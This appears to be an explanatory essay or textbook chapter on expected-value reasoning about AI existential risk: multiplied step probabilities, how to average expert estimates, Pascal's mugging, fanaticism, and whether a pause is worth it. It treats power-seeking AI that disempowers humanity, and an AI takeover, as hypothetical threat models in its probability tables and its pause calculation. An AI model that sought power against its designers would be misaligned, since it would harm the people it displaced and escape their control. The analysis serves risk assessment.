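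Uncertainty can justify caution even when catastrophe is unlikely. In the running example, delay is better with only a 20% chance of catastrophe. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* makes this kind of argument. One critic objected that superintelligence has far less than a 1% chance of arriving in any particular decade unless we have evidence to the contrary. The objection has the right form because it gives a starting estimate that evidence can change. There was plenty of such evidence by July 2026, when leading companies thought they might be close to automating AI research.

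### Multiplying the steps

A common way to estimate the risk is to break the path to catastrophe into steps and multiply their probabilities. Six steps at 80% each give 0.8⁶, or 26%. Carlsmith's report uses this method, with each probability conditional on the earlier steps having happened.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes feasible to build AI that can plan and act strategically at a high level | 65% |
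| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Systems that would seek power against their designers' wishes are much easier to build than safe ones, and still attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems do seek power, and cause enormous damage | 65% |
| They disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| All six | 5% |

Other researchers who reviewed the report and put in their own numbers got estimates ranging from less than one in a million to more than 75%.

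Whether each estimate assumes that the earlier steps happen makes a great difference. If someone gives each of six steps an 80% chance without assuming that the others happen, the chance of all six could be anywhere from 0% to 80%. It is 80% if the steps always happen together, for example because they all depend on whether alignment turns out to be hard. A common criticism of lists like Carlsmith's, which he discusses himself, is that people don't raise their estimates for later steps enough. If AI systems have already grabbed power and done enormous damage, human defences have proved worse than expected, so the next step is more likely than it seems now.

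A chain also covers only one route to catastrophe. Carlsmith's is about AI that seeks power, and leaves out, for instance, somebody using AI to design a deadly pathogen. If two independent routes each had a 26% chance of leading to catastrophe, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 45%.

The same arithmetic can make survival look unlikely. Someone who lists six things that must all go right, and gives each an 80% chance, will put the chance of catastrophe at 74%. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways humanity might survive: AI never develops dangerous abilities, people ban it, its goals turn out to be harmless, or people keep it safe. Catastrophe requires all four to fail. The risk is about 6% if each has a 50% chance of saving us after the previous ones have failed, and about 66% if each has only a 10% chance.

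Vredenburgh objects that one success might not be enough. Even if AI never developed dangerous abilities, its use throughout the economy, politics and the military could gradually make those systems fragile, as years of deregulation did to banks before the financial crisis. If this fragility created a 5% risk of catastrophe in the worlds counted as safe, the total risk would rise from 6% to 11%. Neither way of drawing up the list is a mistake, but anyone who gets a reassuring or alarming answer from one should check whether the other gives roughly the same result.

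### Averaging over uncertain risks

Suppose we think the risk of catastrophe is equally likely to be 0.1% or 20%. To calculate expected value, we should use the ordinary average of the two, 10.05%. Out of 2,000 worlds like ours, 1,000 would have the lower risk and 1,000 the higher. We would expect one catastrophe in the first group and 200 in the second, for a total of 201 in 2,000, or 10.05%.

Some people would instead use the geometric mean, which is the square root of the two numbers multiplied together. This gives 1.4%, which could lead to a different decision. Suppose a policy would halve the risk, but its drawbacks would be as bad as adding two percentage points of risk. The policy is worthwhile if the risk is 10.05%, because it removes about five points, but not if the risk is 1.4%, because it removes less than one.

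Bates ran into this problem when he used Carlsmith's steps to answer the Future Fund's question. He surveyed 42 people who follow the subject, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginal experts, and asked them for a probability at each step. A computer then picked one person's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplied the answers, repeating this 5,000 times. The risk was below 3% in about half of these runs and 50% or more in about 5% of them. One very low answer makes the whole product low, and high answers at other steps can't make up for it because no probability exceeds 100%.

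Bates concluded that we probably live in a low-risk world, with a best estimate of 1.6%. He got this figure by converting each result into odds, taking the geometric mean, and converting that back into a probability. Critics on the forum where he posted the essay noticed that the ordinary average of the same results was about 9.7%. Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023) lists the essay among six winning entries that shared $225,000.

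One critic used a bet to show why people should act on the ordinary average. Coin A is fair. Coin B lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, and the two possibilities are equally likely. You win $80 if both coins land heads, and otherwise lose $20. Your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, which averages 25%, so you gain $5 on average. Using the geometric mean of the odds instead gives a chance of about 9%. Anyone who believed that figure would expect to lose $11 on average and would turn down a good bet.

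Bates answered that no single figure could represent such a wide spread of results, and compared using one to ordering trousers with 1.97 legs because that is the average number of legs per person. He has a point about some decisions. A safety programme might work well where the risk is moderate and achieve nothing where catastrophe is nearly certain, so we need to know its effect in each kind of world before we take an average. We still have to average those effects, though, and we should use the ordinary arithmetic mean.

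The Future Fund had given 3% as an example of an estimate low enough to change its plans considerably. Bates claimed to have found a risk below that level, but the corrected average is 9.7%. His observation that most of the simulated worlds have a low risk still holds, because it is compatible with that average.

Another reader thought the more serious fault was treating the steps as independent. Suppose there are two steps and two respondents, one of whom answers 90% to both, which multiplies to 81%, while the other answers 10% to both, which gives 1%. Their average is 41%. If a computer picks the answer for each step separately at random, half of its runs combine a 90% with a 10% to give 9%, and the average falls to 25%. When pessimists are pessimistic about every step, picking the answers separately makes the risk look smaller than the average of the respondents' own estimates. Uncertainty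 about each step doesn't have this effect by itself, since with independent steps the average of the products equals the product of the averages.

### Combining other people's opinions

The geometric mean has better support when it is used to combine several people's estimates into one, but *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the ordinary average. It discusses a case where one expert gives an event a 1% chance and another gives it 10%. The geometric mean of the odds produces 3.2%, and the ordinary average is 5.5%.

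If we are sure that one of the experts is right but have no idea which, this is the same problem as being unsure about the risk, and 5.5% is correct. But usually each expert knows something the other doesn't, and neither is exactly right. Supporters of the geometric mean say it has predicted complex events better than the ordinary average. They also point out that under ordinary averaging, one person out of ten who is certain of doom keeps the group's estimate at 10% or above, whatever the others think. Their opponents reply that a single answer of zero makes the geometric mean zero.

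Reasonable people can choose either method for combining opinions. The critic who proposed the coin bet accepted geometric means for that purpose, and insisted on the ordinary average only for the uncertainty that remained.

### What surveys and tournaments have found

AI Impacts, the project that Grace leads, runs the best-known survey of AI researchers. In 2022, 48% of 738 machine learning researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, according to figures quoted in *AI 6 Agents of Change*. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents who had published at leading AI conferences, roughly 15% of those invited.

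The 2023 survey included three differently worded questions about human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. The median answer was 5% for two of them and 10% for the third, while the averages ranged from 14% to 19%. The 10% was for a catastrophe that happens because people can't control AI, whereas one of the 5% answers was for a catastrophe caused by AI in any way, which can't be less likely. Different respondents answered each question, so some of the gap may be due to chance, but it suggests that many of them hadn't worked out a precise view.

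The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get more careful answers with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting competitions. They made, debated and revised their forecasts over four months in 2022, with incentives for accuracy and for giving reasons that improved other people's forecasts. The median superforecaster's final estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, and the median AI expert's was 3%. The forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

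The format in which people answer can affect their estimates more than who they are. The organisers also asked members of the public about extinction. The median estimate was a few per cent among people who answered in percentages, but less than one in ten million among others who answered in odds after seeing the odds of some rare events, such as dying from a lightning strike. Few people have an intuition for the difference between 1% and 0.0001%, and someone typing a percentage is unlikely to think of the smaller number.

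Further discussion hasn't brought the two sides much closer. In 2023 the Institute had 22 people who disagreed about AI spend weeks looking for the source of their disagreement. The worried group's final estimate was around 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues used interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to draw up 75 questions about the nearer future whose answers might change people's minds. A 2025 check of the tournament's questions that had come due found that both groups had underestimated AI progress, but it did little to show whose estimate of extinction to trust.

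The median and the average differ so much that anyone using these surveys has to choose between them. Someone who would trust a randomly chosen respondent from the 2023 survey should use the average, for the same reason that 10.05% was right earlier. Quoting the median of 5% as the risk "according to experts" leaves out how high the most worried quarter of respondents put the risk.

### Whether such estimates are too unreliable to use

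Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates like these. Insurers can work out the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can calculate the risk of an asteroid strike from what they know about asteroids. There are no past cases of extinction caused by AI and no accepted theory of it, so forecasters have to rely on judgement alone.

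Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we also can't easily check that judgement. Superforecasters earned their reputation on ordinary questions, and a forecaster's score hardly suffers if they give a 1% chance to events whose real chance is one in 10,000. They add that a government that restricts what people may do should give them reasons they can accept, and that a hunch expressed as a percentage is not such a reason. They prefer policies that would help whatever the true risk is.

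The usual reply is that a government that declines to state a number still acts as if it had one. In the running example, if *r* is the risk at full speed, full speed scores 100 × (1 − *r*). The delay cuts the risk by a quarter on average, so it scores 98 × (1 − 0.75*r*). The two scores are equal when *r* is about 7.5%. A government that shares the example's other assumptions therefore acts as if the risk were below that level if it chooses full speed, and above it if it chooses delay.

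This reply means we only need to know whether the risk is above or below 7.5%, though it doesn't make the estimates any more reliable. The estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. The superforecasters' 0.38% and the survey's median of 5% favour full speed, while the survey's averages of 14% to 19% favour delay. We would also have to allow for the different dates and definitions behind these figures.

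Narayanan and Kapoor's advice works well for policies that are worth having at any plausible level of risk, such as a cheap safeguard that causes no delay. It works less well for choices like the one between full speed and delay, where neither option is better at every plausible level of risk. Leaving things as they are is one of those options, and it needs as much justification as the other.

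## Acting on small chances of very large losses

Expected value depends on both the probability of a loss and its size, so an estimate of the chance of catastrophe, such as the superforecasters' 0.38% or the survey's median of 5%, is not enough to decide what to do. People who think the chance is small often conclude, mistakenly, that they can ignore it. Others make the mistake of thinking the loss would be so great that any chance of it is enough to decide what to do.

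Suppose the risk at full speed in the running example is 1% instead of 20%. The two-year delay still removes a quarter of the risk on average. We also add a safeguard that halves the risk but causes a slight delay, which reduces the value of a good transition to 99.9.

| Option | Risk of catastrophe | Score if we ignore the risk | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 1% | 100 | 99 |
| Full speed with the safeguard | 0.5% | 99.9 | 99.4 |
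| Two-year delay | 0.75% | 98 | 97.3 |
| Never building advanced AI | 0% | 10 | 10 |

Someone who rounds 1% down to zero goes at full speed and skips a safeguard worth having. Refusing all risk means never building advanced AI, which gives up nearly 90 points to avoid a loss of half a point. The delay isn't worthwhile here either, because the risk would have to be above about 7.5%.

### Rounding down to zero

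In 2017 Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, argued in *Scientific American* that there was plenty of time to make AI safe, because AI had developed gradually and apocalyptic predictions had a "zero percent historical success rate". But anyone alive to check predictions of human extinction would find that they had all failed, since a correct one would leave nobody to check it. Even taken at face value, the record doesn't imply zero risk. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from a run of failures, gives the next prediction about a 1% chance of being right after a hundred have failed. Without the inference from past failures to zero risk, Shermer's conclusion depends entirely on AI continuing to develop gradually.

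Physicists have made a similar mistake. When critics feared that experiments at CERN, the particle physics laboratory, might destroy the Earth, some of its scientists answered that the probability was very small, or at worst comparable to natural extinction risks, and that the experiments were therefore safe enough. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) calls these arguments naive. A one-in-50-million chance of killing 8.2 billion people amounts to 164 expected deaths, and few laboratories would run an experiment with that expected toll. At one chance in a quadrillion, the expected toll is less than a hundred-thousandth of a death. The physicists' conclusion may well be right, but the case for it is weaker without estimates of how small the probability is and what the experiment is worth.

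Small percentages are easy to misread. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They would reserve "techno-optimist" for someone whose figure was about a thousand times lower. They also observe that 1% and 0.01% both sound low to most people. For human extinction, a 1% chance means 82 million expected deaths and a 0.01% chance means 820,000, counting only people alive today. Khan was describing her outlook rather than defending a policy, so her remark contains no policy conclusion to correct.

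### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

The opposite mistake has a famous ancestor. In the seventeenth century Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to believe in God even if God probably doesn't exist. A believer who is wrong loses some time and some pleasures, while a believer who is right gains eternal happiness. If *p* is the probability that God exists and *c* is what belief costs in this life, then

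$$EV(\text{believe}) = p \times \infty - (1-p) \times c = \infty$$

for every *p* above zero. As Philosophy Now's *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* puts it, "any chance of infinite gains or losses should be immediately motivating".

One problem with Pascal's wager is that other religions also promise an infinite reward for belief. The New Republic quotes Denis Diderot's reply to Pascal that "An imam could say just the same." Another problem is that any chance of an infinite reward, however small, has infinite expected value. A person who tosses a coin to decide whether to believe has half the chance of the reward, but half of infinity is still infinity, so the wager doesn't show that believing is better than tossing the coin.

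Pascal's mugging is a version of Pascal's wager without the infinities. Yudkowsky described it in 2007 and Bostrom in 2009, according to *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020). A stranger threatens something astronomically bad unless you hand over your money. You are almost certain that he is lying, but the threat is so large that your expected loss from refusing is greater than the loss of the money. The paper's example is an AI that cares only about paperclips and meets someone who claims to control the universe. If he threatens to destroy 10²⁰ paperclips, and the AI thinks there is a one in a trillion chance that he can, it should give up as many as 100 million paperclips to stop him.

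There are good practical reasons not to pay the mugger. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* points out that people reason badly about probabilities below one in a billion, and at that level they also have to consider other far-fetched possibilities, such as a mugger who punishes only those who pay. The essay also cites the optimiser's curse. If we estimate the value of many actions and choose the one that looks best, we have probably overestimated its value, and the error tends to be larger for speculative actions. Someone who follows expected value can accept all of this and assign a much lower probability to the mugger's claim. It is harder to say what they should do if paying still has the higher expected value.

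### Whether concern about AI is a Pascal's wager

The novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow thinks that concern about AI repeats Pascal's argument. On a panel with him in Montreal in April 2026, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio insisted that because superhuman AI might do terrible things, it was wildly irresponsible not to reduce the risk. In Pluralistic's *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (2026), Doctorow called Bengio's argument an AI version of the wager and asked, "how do you know when you've lost?" More than $1.4 trillion had gone into the attempt to build a godlike AI, he wrote, and its backers could always say that more money was needed.

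That is a fair question to ask people who are paying to build superintelligence, but Bengio wants to pay for protection from it. Bengio also doesn't rely on a tiny probability, since Doctorow himself describes him as very certain that superhuman AI is coming. Doctorow doesn't believe that current techniques will lead to intelligence at all. If he is right, Bengio's worry deserves little weight, but the comparison with Pascal doesn't help to settle that factual dispute. Without the comparison, Doctorow's dismissal of the risk is weaker because it depends on this one premise about current techniques. He ends with an offer that avoids the dispute. He and Bengio both want open, auditable technology run as an international public good, so they could start by building that.

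Narayanan and Kapoor use the label more carefully. They write that some people give extinction an unfathomably large negative value because it would prevent all future lives, and conclude that it should be everyone's top priority all the time. That argument does resemble Pascal's, because it works equally well for any probability above zero. But they also accept that a 10% risk over a few decades would "obviously be high enough" to make AI a top priority, and they dispute only the reliability of the estimates.

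They go on to say that even a 1% risk of killing billions of people would have drastic implications, such as spending vastly more on safety and considering a halt to AI development. This inference is hasty because it counts the whole risk as a policy's benefit, when the benefit is only the part of the risk that the policy removes. In the table above, where the risk is 1%, stopping AI for good is by far the worst option and the safeguard is the best. So the comparison with Pascal doesn't support their opposition to restricting AI, and that opposition is weaker to the extent that it needs support beyond their doubts about the estimates.

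*AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that people who work on AI safety, when asked for their probability of extinction within a decade, gave figures like 10%, 20% or 50%. None gave one in a sextillion and appealed to the size of the future. The article's own guess is about 1%, roughly the share of people who have red hair. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that warnings of a very large disaster deserve attention even when the disaster is fairly unlikely. This principle would forbid almost everything if it applied to every imaginable disaster, but *Big Bang, Low Bar* likewise describes the claimed probabilities for AI as "very far from tiny".

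### The chance of making a difference

A high p(doom) doesn't fully answer the charge that AI safety work is a Pascal's mugging. *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* gives an example in which God will flip a coin at the end of time, sending everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger offers to make it land heads in return for your wallet, and you think there is only a tiny chance that he can. He replies that this can't be a mugging, because the probability of hell is 50%. But you would be paying to change that probability, and the change is minuscule.

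The calculation must therefore use the difference between acting and not acting. The mathematician Timothy Gowers did this in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (October 2026), where he explained why he had agreed to advise a new institute that applies mathematics to AI safety. He wrote that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. The figure is correct whether the risk falls from 30% to 29.9% or from 1% to 0.9%. He doesn't claim to know whether mathematicians can achieve a reduction of that size.

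For one person the change is much smaller. If 10,000 people working on safety together lower the risk by one percentage point, each lowers it by one in a million on average, which is still worth 8,200 expected lives. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* observes that we routinely insure against or try to prevent dangers that unlikely. The piece with the story about God's coin suggests that most readers can have a larger effect than that, because they are only a few acquaintances away from a president or the head of an AI company.

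Several commenters on the story added that the answer depends on who is choosing. A government deciding whether to regulate AI can plausibly change the risk a great deal, so a high p(doom) is nearly enough to answer the charge of Pascal's mugging. A person choosing a career needs the extra premise that their own work would help. One commenter also argued that the worry about mugging fails when many small actions add up to a large one. If 10,000 people each decline to act because their own contribution is tiny, they all lose a benefit that each would have voted to secure. *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager* similarly treats as absurd the conclusion that nobody should work on AI risk merely because no individual is likely to prevent extinction.

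Elections have the same structure. If your vote has one chance in ten million of deciding an election, and the better result is worth $1,000 to each of 100 million people, your vote has an expected value of $10,000 to the country. A reply in the thread *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?* disputes the comparison, because everyone who votes also helps to keep democracy working, even if their vote doesn't change the result. A donation to a safety project that fails may have no similar benefit.

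### "Any risk is too much"

Some people who reject the comparison with Pascal's wager still treat any risk, however small, as decisive. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* concludes that we should press ahead without restraint only with technologies "that we know for certain won't cause human extinction". Yet it also says that most technologies, including malaria vaccines, have a tiny but nonzero, "truly Pascalian" chance of causing extinction. Taken literally, its rule would require restraint with the vaccines too.

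CryptoSlate's *‘People deserve to know this threat is coming’* argues that an extinction risk of 10% to 25% is far too high and adds that "there is no permitted percentage" for deaths from vaccines. It then says that vaccines kill fewer than one person in millions of doses. Regulators allow those deaths because the diseases kill many more people. There is no fixed permitted percentage because the acceptable number of deaths depends on what would happen without the vaccine. The article's conclusion about a 10% to 25% risk can still hold, but only if building AI in this way is compared with doing something else.

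A one-in-a-million risk of extinction can't be unacceptable in itself, since every option may carry at least that much risk. Suppose a ban on some kind of AI would remove a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, but enforcing it would add a risk of two in a million, perhaps because states might go to war over violations. A rule against accepting any such risk would rule out both having the ban and not having it. On these numbers, the ban is worse, because it leads to 16,400 expected deaths rather than 8,200. If enforcement added only half a chance in a million, the ban would be better, unless people lost too much by giving up the technology.

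A person could instead compare options by their risk of extinction alone, using everything else only to break ties. This rule is consistent, but it breaks the third of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, that any outcome between the best and worst is as good as some gamble between those two. It would require us to give up every benefit of a technology to lower the risk of extinction by one in a trillion. Hardly anyone who calls a risk unacceptable means this. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) says that almost nobody would tolerate a one-in-ten risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor, but people who would refuse that risk still willingly board planes with a much smaller chance of crashing.

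Two other arguments look like this mistake but needn't involve it. Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, asks whether we can "collectively take that chance" while we aren't sure that AIs smarter than people would act in our interests. This is a reasonable question to start from, though we can't answer it without knowing how unsure we are and how risky the alternatives are. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), Häggström argues that the possibility of a superintelligence discovering objective moral truths, and treating us well because of them, makes catastrophe less likely but leaves its probability above zero. This is enough for his conclusion, which is only that a risk exists. He adds that he is not making a Pascal's wager argument. To recommend a costly policy, he would need to show that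 the probability is more than just nonzero.

### When rare losses dominate the average

Rare disasters can account for most of the average loss even when their probability isn't tiny. Suppose floods cost a town $1 million in an ordinary year, but each year there is a 1% chance of a flood that costs $1 billion. The average yearly loss is about $11 million, and $10 million of that comes from the rare flood. There is a 60% chance that the town has not had such a flood in the past 50 years. If it hasn't, a planner who relied on those years would underestimate the average loss by a factor of 11.

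The average loss depends on how fast the probability falls as the losses grow. If losses ten times as large are 20 times as rare, each tenfold step in size adds half as much to the average as the step before, so the average stays finite. If they are only five times as rare, each step adds twice as much as the one before, and the average grows without limit unless there is a largest possible loss.

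In 2009, the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman made small chances of very large losses central to an argument about climate change. We have limited evidence about how the climate responds to greenhouse gases, so we can't rule out extreme warming. Under the assumptions of his "dismal theorem", as outcomes get worse, their probability falls more slowly than their harm grows. The expected loss is then infinite, and society should give up almost anything today to make the future slightly safer. Weitzman didn't recommend doing that, but concluded that the results of a cost-benefit analysis may depend mainly on what the analyst assumes about the worst cases.

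William Nordhaus, who built one of the main economic models of climate change, replied that the theorem holds only if extreme outcomes are likely enough and human welfare falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. The second condition implies that people would pay nearly everything they have to remove a tiny chance of complete collapse, but they don't behave that way about asteroids. If there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be, the expected loss is finite.

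Weitzman mentioned runaway computer systems as another disaster that might be comparable to extreme climate change, but he didn't apply the theorem to them. The theorem can't produce an infinite loss in the running example, because the worst outcome there is worth 0. His warning about worst cases still applies, since that outcome accounts for the whole expected loss at full speed.

### The dispute over tiny probabilities

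Philosophers disagree about whether to follow expected value when the probability is tiny and the stakes are enormous. In *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), Christian Tarsney quotes a calculation by Bostrom, who estimated that the future could hold the equivalent of 10⁵² human lives. Bostrom wrote that even if this estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, lowering existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times a billion lives. (These numbers give 10³⁰ lives, ten billion times more than he stated.) Tarsney observes that even hardened utilitarians may find this troubling.

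*A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, shows why it is hard to avoid giving up a safe option for a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. Suppose you are about to die but hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. Someone offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of ten years, which seems a good trade. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the chance by 99.9%. After 50,000 swaps that each looked sensible, you have about two chances in 10²² of living happily for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and you will almost certainly die today.

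Beckstead and Thomas argue that every theory has one of three unattractive implications. Under a reckless theory, every swap is worth making. Under a timid theory, at least one swap isn't, so it is sometimes right to pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. Under the third kind of theory, each ticket is better than the one before but the last isn't better than the first, which violates the second of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. They conclude only that the alternatives to recklessness are unattractive too, not that recklessness is correct.

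Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) goes further and argues for accepting the reckless conclusion. Wilkinson thinks those who reject it may have to let their decisions depend on irrelevant facts. If extra value matters less when the world already contains a lot of it, then the right choice between two charities could depend on how happy people were in ancient Egypt, which neither charity can affect. Wilkinson finds it absurd that a donor might have to study Egyptology before choosing. The drawback of his own view is that it requires handing over money to any mugger who promises a large enough reward, however unlikely the mugger is to deliver it.

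Bradley Monton defends the other side in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). He would treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero, because each of us has only one life and may reasonably refuse to spend it on something that almost certainly won't happen. His own threshold is around one in two quadrillion. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, because men of that age ignore that risk.

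Thresholds also cause problems. Someone who ignores any risk below one in 10,000 could take 10,000 separate risks of one in 20,000 each, and would have a 39% chance of disaster. Applying the threshold to the whole series avoids this, but we need to know which choices belong to the same series. Under Buffon's rule, each of the 10,000 safety workers would also ignore their one-in-a-million contribution, even though together they lower the risk by one percentage point.

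Tarsney proposes a middle way, which requires us to prefer one option to another only if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value and more likely to reach at least one. He argues that this rule agrees with expected value in most ordinary decisions when we are already very uncertain, for reasons unrelated to our choice, about how good the world will be. The rule leaves us free to refuse the mugger. It also leaves open many choices that expected value would settle.

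Nobody in this dispute proposes ignoring probabilities anywhere near as high as 1%, so none of them would let a government ignore a 1% risk of extinction. They disagree about much smaller probabilities, such as Bostrom's example of reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point.

### Thorstad's criticisms of existential-risk arithmetic

Some of the largest numbers may be wrong even if we follow expected value all the way. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that a high risk of extinction can make it less valuable to prevent extinction this century, because humanity may not last long afterwards. In his simplest model, every century that humanity survives is worth *v* and every century carries the same risk *r*. Surviving this one is then worth *v*/*r*, counting the centuries that may follow. If we remove a fraction *f* of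 this century's risk, the gain is

$$f r \times \frac{v}{r} = f v$$

Removing all of this century's risk is worth exactly one century of human life, whether the risk is 20% or 2%, because the size of the risk cancels out of the calculation. That value is large but not astronomical.

In *Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, Thorstad adds that many calculations confuse the risk in one century with the total risk over all future centuries. An intervention now mostly affects the risk in this century, whereas a figure like Bostrom's refers to the total risk. For humanity to have even a 10⁻²⁰ chance of surviving for a billion years, the risk per century would have to average below about one in 200,000. So a tiny change in total risk may require enormous changes in the risk in millions of future centuries. Thorstad also objects that these calculations ignore the other risks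 humanity will face and assume that the population will grow to fill the available space, although birth rates are falling in much of the world.

The usual reply is that we live in a "time of perils", when the risk is high but will become very low if we survive, perhaps because a safe superintelligence would protect us. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in each century after that, surviving this century gives us an expected 10,000 more. Lowering this century's risk by one percentage point then adds 100 expected centuries, compared with about five years if the risk stays at 20% for ever. Thorstad doubts that we have good reasons to expect such a steep and lasting fall.

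His opponents needn't be confident in the time of perils. If we give it only a 1% chance, and otherwise expect the risk to stay at 20%, one percentage point is still worth a little over a century on average, 20 times as much as if we ruled out a fall in risk. Thorstad's corrections therefore weaken Bostrom's conclusion, which now needs a premise about the risk in later centuries as well as a willingness to act on tiny probabilities. They don't affect Gowers's figure of eight million lives, because it counts people alive today.

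## Working out what a pause or slowdown is worth

Supporters of the PauseAI movement often hear that they ignore the benefits of good AI, or that stopping AI progress would itself be a disaster. One supporter replied on the forum LessWrong with an expected value calculation that compares building superintelligence by 2034 with waiting until 2100. The author assumes a 50% chance that it goes well if built by 2034, which they think is generous to optimists, and a 70% chance if we wait, because safety research would have time to catch up.

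The author measures value in dollars and counts a future without superintelligence as zero. Success in 2034 is worth 10²⁶ dollars, roughly the combined GDP of a trillion Earths. Success in 2100 is worth 1% less because of the deaths and suffering AI could have prevented in the meantime. Failure costs 10¹⁸ dollars, which values a trillion future lives at a million dollars each.

$$EV(2034) = 0.5 \times 10^{26} - 0.5 \times 10^{18} \approx 5 \times 10^{25}$$

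$$EV(2100) = 0.7 \times 0.99 \times 10^{26} - 0.3 \times 10^{18} \approx 7 \times 10^{25}$$

The author doesn't think any reasonable choice of numbers would change the conclusion that pausing is right, and the conclusion does hold under large changes to several of them. If pausing reduces the value of success by only 1%, it is worth doing if it raises the chance of success from 50% to more than about 50.5%. If it raises the chance to 70%, it is worth doing unless it reduces the value of success by more than about 29%.

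A commenter objected that civilisation might collapse without superintelligence, but the chance of collapse between 2034 and 2100 would have to be about 28% to reverse the result. The commenter also thought a universe full of AIs could have some value. The author conceded that anyone who thinks an AI takeover would be good can favour rushing, though on these numbers a takeover would have to be worth more than 95% as much as success.

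### When only people alive now count

The result does reverse for someone who takes the person-affecting view. Bostrom's figures, which put the go/no-go threshold at 97%, give people an average of 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 years after a successful launch. A 50% chance of 1,400 years is worth 700 years. If people die at a constant rate of 2.5% a year, only 19% of those alive in 2034 will live to 2100. Waiting therefore gives each person about a 13% chance of 1,400 years, plus an average of 32 years in the meantime, for a total of about 220 years. Even if success in 2100 were certain, the total would be only about 300.

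Someone can consistently count only people who are now alive, so the author is wrong to say that no reasonable numbers reverse the result. Reasonable numbers do reverse it for a pause lasting until 2100, but not for every pause. For example, if five years of work could raise the chance of success from 50% to 70%, waiting five years would be worth about 870 years of life, compared with 700 for launching immediately.

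### Pauses that fail

The LessWrong calculation also assumes that the pause will last until 2100. Governments that attempt a pause may not manage to keep it going, and a failed attempt could be worse than none. Suppose that in the running example a failed attempt delays nothing but leaves a 25% risk of catastrophe instead of 20%, perhaps because less careful developers have gained ground. A failed attempt is then worth 75, a two-year delay that holds is worth 83.3, and full speed is worth 80. If *h* is the probability that the pause holds, attempting it is better than full speed when

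$$83.3h + 75(1-h) > 80, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad h > 60\%$$

More generally, if a pause gains *G* when it holds and loses *D* when it fails, both compared with full speed, the break-even probability of it holding is *D*/(*D* + *G*). In the LessWrong calculation, a pause that holds adds 20 percentage points to the chance of success. If a failed pause left a 40% chance of success, 10 points lower than at full speed, the break-even probability would be about one third. If a failed pause did no damage, any chance of it holding would be enough.

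Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. For example, a national security exemption could push AI work into the military, or a pause that came too early could make people unwilling to pause again. One reader called most of the list straw men and thought the worry about pausing too early made more sense in 2023 than in 2026. Whoever is right, we can't tell from the length of the list how likely failure is or how much damage it would do. Bostrom also mentions that a failed campaign might do some good, such as by increasing funding for safety research.

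The last danger on his list is that a short pause turns into a permanent ban. In the running example, never building advanced AI is worth only 10, so a two-year delay is worse than full speed if it has more than about a 4.5% chance of becoming permanent. Being able to lift a pause is therefore valuable.

Including the possibility that the pause fails weakens the LessWrong post's conclusion. A supporter of the pause now has to argue that it is likely enough to hold and eventually end.

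### Deciding when to stop waiting

So far we have compared launching now with launching at one later date. If safety research keeps reducing the risk, we can work out the best time to launch. Let *p* be the risk of catastrophe if we launch today, and suppose research reduces it by a fraction *k* each year. Let *m* be the hazard of waiting, the yearly chance of losing the benefits of a launch because we waited. For an individual, *m* is the yearly chance of dying before the launch.

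One more year of waiting raises the chance of a successful launch by about *kp*. It also carries a chance *m* of losing the 1 − *p* chance of success we already have. Waiting is worthwhile as long as *kp* is greater than *m*(1 − *p*), so we should launch when

$$p = \frac{m}{k+m}$$

If the risk starts at *p*₀, it takes (1/*k*) × ln(*p*₀/*p*) years to fall to that level.

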